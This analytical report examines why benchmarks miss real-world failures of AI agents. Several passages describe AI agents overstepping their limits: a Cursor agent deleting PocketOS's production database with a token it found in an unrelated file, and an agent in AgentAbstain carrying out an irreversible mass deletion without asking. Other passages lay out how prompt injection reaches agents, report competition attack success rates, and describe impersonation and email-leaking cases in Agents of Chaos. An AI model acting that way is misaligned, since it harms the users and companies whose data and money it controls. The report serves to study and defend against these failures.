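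Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting resources. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that do not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models solved every time. A new numbering system shows whether a change requires old results to be rerun, only regraded, or neither.

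Under the generous limits, an agent that needs seven hours gets the same credit as one that needs ten minutes. This makes the scores a cleaner measure of ability but a poorer guide to deployments with deadlines.

### Two periods of worse answers from Claude

Faults can also appear after a model is released. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025.

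The first was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some customers got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

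On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt the model's output. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for those chips. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and with some batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. Engineers had added a workaround for a rounding problem in December 2024, and it happened to hide this fault. In August 2025, they fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

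Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. With a fault the size of the first one, 0.8% of tasks would go to the wrong server. Even if all of them failed, the average score would fall by at most 0.8 points, which is well within the variation between identical runs. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

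The second period, in March and April 2026, involved the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to its products. None of them affected direct access to the models, so benchmarks run that way would not have shown the problem.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, which the company accepted in return for speed. It had misjudged what users wanted, and reversed the change on 7 April after they said they would rather wait.

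The evaluations missed the other two. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness keep deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark task that starts fresh and runs without a break would never trigger this bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

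On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

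Some early signs of the problem appeared in users' own records. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although the postmortem does not confirm every claim in her analysis. The article also quotes a user who said that people notice a decline in a conversation, but in an automated pipeline it may not be visible until several tasks later.

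In the ten-step refund, if the success rate per step fell from 95% to 94%, the share of correct refunds would fall from 60% to 54%. A test of single steps could easily miss that one-point drop. If the agents share a harness and a provider, any agent that checks the others gets worse at the same time.

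## Permissions, deadlines and actions too fast to stop

A wrong answer does harm only once someone acts on it, and an agent with tools can act on its own answers within seconds. The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do and whether anyone can stop the action before it takes effect or undo it later. Model benchmarks seldom measure this damage, because testers usually run agents in copies of an environment that they reset afterwards.

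People can prevent lasting harm only if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose a fault makes the payments agent in the refund service issue five unjustified refunds a minute, at $40 each, starting at 2 a.m. If staff notice when they arrive at 9 a.m., the company has lost 7 × 60 × 5 × $40 = $84,000. If the company instead holds every refund for a day before the money leaves, the model makes the same mistakes, but staff can cancel all 2,100 refunds.

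### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while it was still unresolved. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account soon afterwards in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

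The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. According to both accounts, nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do so, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs that send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, so an agent working on staging could reach the live database. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to as little as a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious.

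A single command then deleted the volume. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately and required no confirmation. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reports deleting the wrong production volume earlier, on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletions through the API are immediate and permanent. The customer describes the deletion as their own mistake and mentions no AI agent.

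According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway did recover the data, which supports it on the main point, and Tom's Hardware quotes a message from Crane confirming this on 27 April. But PocketOS couldn't reach those copies itself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

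The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was fast for a person but far too late to stop it. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Ten minutes would have been plenty of time if the dashboard's 48-hour delay had applied. Railway has since added the delay to its API and postponed the deletion of backups, changes that don't require a better model.

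When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it said it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but an explanation a model writes afterward is new text, not a record of how it chose the action. The rule it quoted was also narrower than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, but the agent had used Railway's API. Crane is still right that instructions to a model are only advice, so the tokens and the API have to enforce the limits.

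### Amazon and the Kiro coding agent

A similar case at Amazon is less well documented. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment."

Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, had caused the outage, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

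The two accounts are compatible on the sequence of events. According to the news site The Decoder, Amazon said that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. An engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but Amazon's statement doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which gives a second person a chance to object before a change takes effect.

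### What it takes to undo an action

An agent may have permission to do something that nobody can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for undoing an action exactly:

- Someone must have a full record of the previous state.
- The person or organisation the agent acts for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

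PocketOS met only the first condition. Railway had copies, but PocketOS couldn't restore the data without Railway's help, and the rental businesses spent a working day without their records.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo. R0 covers actions that leave nothing to undo, such as reading a file, and R4 covers the least reversible, including anything that sends information to outsiders. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and 115 of the 203 tools above R0 fell into R4. These labels are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Most of the rest were higher, so the draft may understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo.

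The same tool can be reversible in one deployment and irreversible in another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades agents' actions by severity, lists adding text to a file as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a system that first saves a private copy of the file, and in all 15 cases that met its conditions, the copy restored the file exactly. A company therefore can't tell from a list of tools which actions can be undone without checking what its own system saves.

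Restoring even a good copy can erase later changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file also erased changes someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but edits to the same passage required a decision about what to keep. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created returned the database to its original state but also deleted a row added later. If the refund company restored last night's order database to fix one bad entry, it would lose today's orders.

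One safeguard is to ask a person before any action that is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool reads or writes data, produced 1,895. Classifying actions by reversibility didn't reduce the interruptions, and people who face many routine requests may start approving them without reading them.

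An agent left to decide when to ask for confirmation may fail to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes Gemini 3 Flash carrying out an irreversible mass deletion and publishing an internal analysis to a wide audience, both without asking. In another case, a $5 million transfer from a personal account failed only because the account lacked the funds. A test that checked only the final balance would have recorded no harm, but the same request could have succeeded if the account had held more money. These are selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail to ask.

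### When the world does not wait

Taking longer to think can prevent some mistakes, but it can also delay a correct action until it is too late. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for coding, customer support and web agents pause the environment while the model decides. In a real refund service, a customer may cancel an order while an agent is still reading about it.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose an action succeeds only if the agent chooses correctly and the situation hasn't changed in the meantime. If changes arrive at random, every *T* seconds on average, and the agent takes *t* seconds to decide, then

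success rate = accuracy × e^(−*t*/*T*)

A fast agent might be 70% accurate and need one second, while a slow one is 90% accurate and needs 20 seconds. If the situation changes every ten minutes on average, the slow agent succeeds 87% of the time and the fast one 70%. If it changes every minute, the slow agent drops to 64% and the fast one only to 69%. On a benchmark that pauses the world while the agents work, the slow agent would score 90% and the fast one 70% in both cases.

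Meta's Gaia2 benchmark, which first appeared in *ARE* (2025), keeps the clock running. Its agents work in a simulated smartphone with email, calendars and other apps. In one timed task, the agent has to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Success at carrying out instructions | Success at timed tasks |
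|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

At high effort, GPT-5 had the best overall score of any model tested but scored zero on the timed tasks. When response time was not counted, its success rate on those tasks rose to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Delay therefore explains part of the failure, but most attempts still failed without it. The harness may have contributed, because it took one step at a time and some tasks required several actions at nearly the same moment. Providers run the same model at very different speeds, so a company's choice of provider could also affect its results on timed tasks.

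Games let researchers control time pressure more precisely. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three games that advance after the model has produced a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step but 0.05 with 4,000. A quick agent chose its moves in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The researchers then ran a quick model and a planning model in parallel and let the quick one read the other's unfinished reasoning. This pair scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 in the hardest games.

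Newer models can also be too slow for tasks that don't pause while they respond. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that scores ready-made options instead of writing out an answer. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the games paused for each decision. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 on a 100-point scale and Jev averaged 13.51. Even short delays can matter. In a game of Snake, one model chose a left turn that was safe when it received the game state, but its answer took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so the turn had become fatal by the time the answer arrived.

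Speed alone was not enough, since some models as fast as Jev scored below 5 and none of them scored above 17. The researchers also had the slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, study Jev's failures between games, when it had time to reason, and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose to 24.19.

Training can also reduce the performance lost to delay. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on the games Frogger and Snake. One copy trained on games that paused while it reasoned, and it lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. Another copy trained under gradually increasing time pressure and received updates while it was still reasoning. It lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones. Copies that reasoned under time pressure also did at least as well as one that didn't reason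 at all.

The researchers chose these games because they move quickly. Few refund decisions have to be made within a second, and a customer would hardly notice a 19-second wait. The results show that a deadline can reverse the ranking of two models, but whether this matters to a company depends on how quickly its own cases change.

### Two failures without language models

Interacting automated systems caused large failures before anyone used language models as agents, and they still do without them. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, begins its explanation with an investment fund that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, as protection against falling prices. The program was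 set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began trading them with one another. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, a 9% target would rise from 900 to 1,800, even with no new buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover.

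Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that this explanation did not convince everyone in the industry. The feedback between volume and selling is a plausible mechanism, but how much of the crash it caused is less certain.

The second failure began at AWS at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that manages DNS records, which tell computers the network address behind a name. The records belonged to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. One program, the Planner, produces plans for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the system can survive the loss of a copy. The failure involved two of them:

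1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. Enactor B quickly applied one of them and started deleting plans that were long out of date.
3. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
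4. Enactor B deleted the old plan, which was now in use. DynamoDB's main address then pointed nowhere, and no Enactor could apply another plan.

As in Leveson's chemical reactor, every program did what its designers had told it to do. The extra copies, added to make the system more reliable, also made the conflict possible.

Engineers found the source after 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. While DynamoDB was down, the system that starts new virtual servers had lost its registrations of the physical machines they run on. When the database came back, the system began registering them all again, but this took so long that requests expired and went back in the queue. No recovery procedure existed for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

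Fixing the original fault did not end the outage. Automatic health checks later tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, and the system took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch off part of the automation to restore that capacity.

### What carries over to AI agents

Multi-agent systems can fail when conditions change between a check and the action that depends on it. A payments agent might check that a customer has not received a refund, spend 19 seconds processing, and then issue one. If another agent issues the same refund during those 19 seconds, the customer is refunded twice. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent this, because the first check was correct. The payment system has to check again at the moment of payment and reject a second refund for the same order.

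Agents that react to a shared number could also create a feedback loop like the one in the Flash Crash. If the refund company's agents approve claims faster whenever the queue grows, and customers resubmit claims that were processed badly, working faster could lengthen the queue. The Flash Crash suggests using an automatic brake in such cases, for example a pause when payouts rise far above normal. When the brake has to work within seconds, a person who needs ten minutes to respond is too slow to apply it.

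The speed of the Flash Crash applies less well to AI agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of their use in finance, notes that high-frequency trading requires decisions within microseconds, which is too fast for models that reason in several steps. Such agents could not have made those 27,000 trades in 14 seconds by reasoning about each one. But an agent that decides slowly can still start a fast process, as PocketOS found. An agent could also launch a trading program that makes thousands of decisions without further input from the agent.

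AWS traced the fault to a specific flaw in its code. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the flaw before turning them back on. Language-model agents may behave differently when engineers rerun the same case, and there may be no single line of code to fix.

Agents also differ from ordinary programs in the range of actions they can take. The Enactors could only apply and delete plans, because engineers had given them no other functions. The agent at PocketOS looked through files, found a token meant for another purpose and used it to delete a database. Limiting an ordinary program's permissions guards against bugs in what it was built to do, but an agent's limits also have to cover actions that nobody expected it to try.

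## What changes when someone is attacking

Most of the failures described so far can happen without an attacker. An attacker can choose inputs to make the system fail and can keep trying, so an average score is a poor measure of the risk.

### Five hundred attempts

Suppose someone attaches a document to a refund claim, with text in it intended to make the company's agents pay a claim they should reject. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

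chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even if *p* is only 0.5%, so that the agents resist 99.5% of attempts, someone who makes 500 attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), and 139 attempts are enough for an even chance.

A low *p* still helps, because an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success. That is 200 attempts at 0.5% but only about 12 at 8.5%. If a successful claim pays $400, the attack is profitable when each attempt costs less than $2 at 0.5%, or less than $34 at 8.5%.

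The company can also limit *n*, the number of attempts. If it blocks a customer after five suspicious claims, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 2.5% when *p* is 0.5%, and 36% when *p* is 8.5%. The limit only works if the company notices the failed attempts and the attacker can't open new accounts. An attacker may also be able to practise elsewhere, since the refund service probably uses a model that anybody can rent.

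Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1.5% of attempts succeed against a third of the service's decisions, and none succeed against the rest. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one decision at random and keeps trying only that one will fail two times out of three, however many attempts they make. If they make 500 attempts on a vulnerable decision, they are almost certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from their successes, so the second unjustified refund may take far fewer attempts than the first.

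### How planted text reaches an agent

In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads text written by an attacker and treats it as an instruction. In a direct attack, the attacker writes to the agent. In an indirect one, the attacker leaves the text in an email, web page or file that the agent will read while working for someone else.

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably shows which words have authority. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) call prompt injection a structural feature of such systems rather than a fixable bug.

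In the refund service, only the intake agent opens customers' attachments, so it might seem enough to test that agent. But planted text can reach the other agents too, as these invented examples show:

| Route | How the text travels | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The intake agent repeats it in the case notes | The policy agent trusts the notes and approves the claim |
| Memory | An agent saves it as guidance for later cases | Other customers' refunds go wrong days later |
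| Tools | An order lookup returns a record that contains it | The payments agent pays the wrong account |
| Shared documents | An outsider edits a document that the agents consult | The agents follow rules the company never wrote |

A second agent can stop some attacks, as it stopped some harmful requests in the delegation experiment, but memory can make an attack worse. If the intake agent saves the planted text and handles 300 more cases before anyone deletes it, one successful attack has exposed 300 customers' claims. A benchmark that resets the agent after every task can't measure this, because the agent never handles a later case with the planted text in memory.

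### Results from two large competitions

The largest measurements come from red-teaming competitions, in which people win prizes for attacks that work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate specified policies. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The two kinds of attack didn't cover quite the same violations, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Still, a company that tests its agents only by typing hostile requests into a chat window is probably missing the attacks that are more likely to succeed.

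A selected set of attacks reached a success rate of nearly 100% against most models within ten queries. By the formula above, a 37% success rate per query gives 99% over ten independent queries, so these attacks must have been far stronger than the average attempt. They also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer competition devoted to indirect attacks. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, an average of about 585 each. One determined person could therefore make the 500 attempts in the refund example.

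In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains the planted text. If the attack succeeds, the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to look further.

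Every model failed against some attacks. The table shows the success rates for five of them and the number of independent attempts that would give an attacker a 50% chance of succeeding, calculated with the retry formula.

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 69 |
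| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 139 |

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for all the models, as they would if *p* stayed constant. But participants reused attacks that worked, and for some models successes came faster once someone had found a strong attack. Success also depended on the model. Participants got Gemini 2.5 Pro to fail in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, so an attacker with a specific goal might never achieve it against Opus.

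The two competitions' success rates are hard to compare because they depend on what counts as an attempt. In the newer competition, participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Its 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%, so their rate evidently doesn't count every attempt equally.

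Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the bound applies only to single-turn attacks, and the rates average over participants of very different skill, so an expert with several turns might do better than the average participant did with one.

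Models' benchmark scores revealed little about their resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and attack success rates was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. With 13 models, the study was too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and within the Claude family the more capable models were also more resistant. Resistance seemed to depend more on who had trained a model than on how capable it was. Staff of several companies whose models were tested are among the authors, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

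The researchers also tested whether attacks that work on one model work on others, which matters for systems that mix models. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

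This is a common-cause failure that an attacker can produce on purpose. If the refund company ran its policy agent on the strongest model and a checker on a weaker one, an attack that got past the policy agent would often get past the checker too. A checker that never reads the customer's text, such as one that compares the payment with the courier's records, would be safer.

Old attacks are also a poor test of a new model. When the researchers reran the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but none were designed for Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as showing that attacks adapted to a defence can easily bypass it, even if it stopped every attack in an earlier test with a fixed set of attacks.

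### Six agents and twenty researchers

The competitions measured how often attacks succeed against one agent within a prepared conversation. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had its own virtual computer, email account and lasting memory. It could run any command and talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Members of the research group owned most of the agents, and the attackers were people with no authority over the agents they targeted. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases where something went wrong. Four of them bear most directly on attacks and on agents that interact.

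In the first, a researcher who didn't own Ash asked it for a list of recent emails and claimed to be short of time. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to the researcher. When asked, it also supplied the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher. Producing an accurate table of emails is an ordinary office task, and a benchmark that checked only the table would have given Ash a perfect score, even though Ash gave the table to someone who shouldn't have received it.

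In the second, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to keep answering each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. They designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a scheduled job, with no end date, to check for new messages. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than Claude Code's instructions use in four steps. But neither agent had a rule for when to stop, and a faster exchange between agents with more expensive tools could run up a large bill.

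The third case is the study's main evidence of an attack spreading between agents. Ash consulted a set of rules for the Discord server in an online document that an outsider could edit. After the outsider changed the rules, Ash tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also sent Jarvis the link to the document without being asked. The attack reached a second agent, but the case doesn't establish that Jarvis followed the rules. *From Spark to Fire*, the experiment with planted errors described earlier, is better evidence of how readily agents adopt what others pass on, although it did not use agents in a live setting.

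In the fourth case, someone impersonated Ash's owner. Ash rejected the false identity in the channel where it had already dealt with the impostor, but accepted it in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation. The impostor then got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and settings, and to hand over administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, so a test that stopped after the first few attempts would have made the agent look secure.

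### Attacks that failed

Many other attacks failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast planted instructions to other agents, but the agent refused every version of the attack, including one with the instructions inside an image. Agents also refused to send email under a forged address and to alter stored messages directly.

Communication between agents can spread an attack, but it also sometimes helped them resist one. When a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a suspicious pattern, and they agreed on a stricter policy.

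In another failed attack, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the supposedly compromised account. They also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on that same account. A pass-or-fail score would have counted two successes, even though the agents would have trusted the impostor if the story had been true.

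Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example of each. They did not count attempts or document every failed one, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the eleven cases. The agents on the two models also did not all face the same attacks. All four cases above involve agents on Kimi K2.5, but the two Claude agents also carried out most of the file commands that strangers gave them.

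The software was also at an early stage. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, people had to step in repeatedly during setup, and the researchers upgraded the framework partway through the study. They had also given the agents very broad permissions. Better software would probably have prevented some of the failures, for example by checking a person's permanent account ID instead of their display name. It is less clear that it would stop an agent from giving 124 email records to a stranger who makes the request sound urgent, when the agent has permission to read those records.

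### A hardened network with nobody guarding it

AI agents can also be the attackers, which makes repeated attempts take much less effort. Testers can measure this ability with a cyber range, a simulated computer network that they let a model attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) originally relied on puzzles adapted from public hacking contests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these puzzles as too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. Testers also learned little from them about how defenders monitor a network.

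In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range The Last Ones. On 1 December, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two ranges differ in what they include:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small, with strong security controls |
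| Route for the attacker | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Automated defences | None | Protection software on the computers |
| Human or AI defenders | None | None |

The entries on defences in The Last Ones come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The article also reports that setting off alarms in The Last Ones carried no penalty.

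Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate from one another, and its administrators use dedicated workstations, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A security company helped AISI build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

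GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under these conditions. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

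A fault in the test network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have a way into the network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same access, in which case the fault doesn't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test models starting both inside and outside it.

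The test network also had no employees using it, no cloud services and no accumulation of old systems. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, as well as the models' own safeguards against misuse. But some real networks may well be easier targets than Zero Energy, because old systems often have known weaknesses and employees can be deceived. AISI also notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' results.

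The most important omission is a security team. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. That could be enough time to stop the attack for a team that notices it in the first hour and can disconnect the affected machines, but not for a company that checks its alerts only in the morning.

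The cost of an attack also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If defenders stopped 95% of attacks, an attacker who could keep trying would need 20 attempts on average to succeed, or about $3,400 at the median cost. This assumes that defenders would still stop 95% of attacks as the attacker learned from each failure, which AISI's test couldn't measure because it had no defenders.

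## Telling a model's fault from a system's fault

When the refund service pays a claim it should have rejected, the company can switch models, or it can change the harness, permissions and checks around the model. To choose, it needs to know which change would have prevented the failure. The answer also helps show whether model benchmarks are enough to judge a deployment. They would be enough if a model's score predicted how often it fails in any system that uses it.

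### Change the model or change the system

To tell whether a failure comes from the model or the system around it, a company can change each in turn while keeping the other fixed. If a new model stops the failure, the old model's weakness contributed to it, although the system may still be badly designed. If changing the system stops the failure, the original model was able to do the job under better conditions. Sometimes either change works, and the company can choose the cheaper one. If neither works alone, the company may need both, or the agents may lack information that no change to the model or system could supply.

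Suppose the refund service had these success rates:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 70% |
| New model | 70% | 95% |

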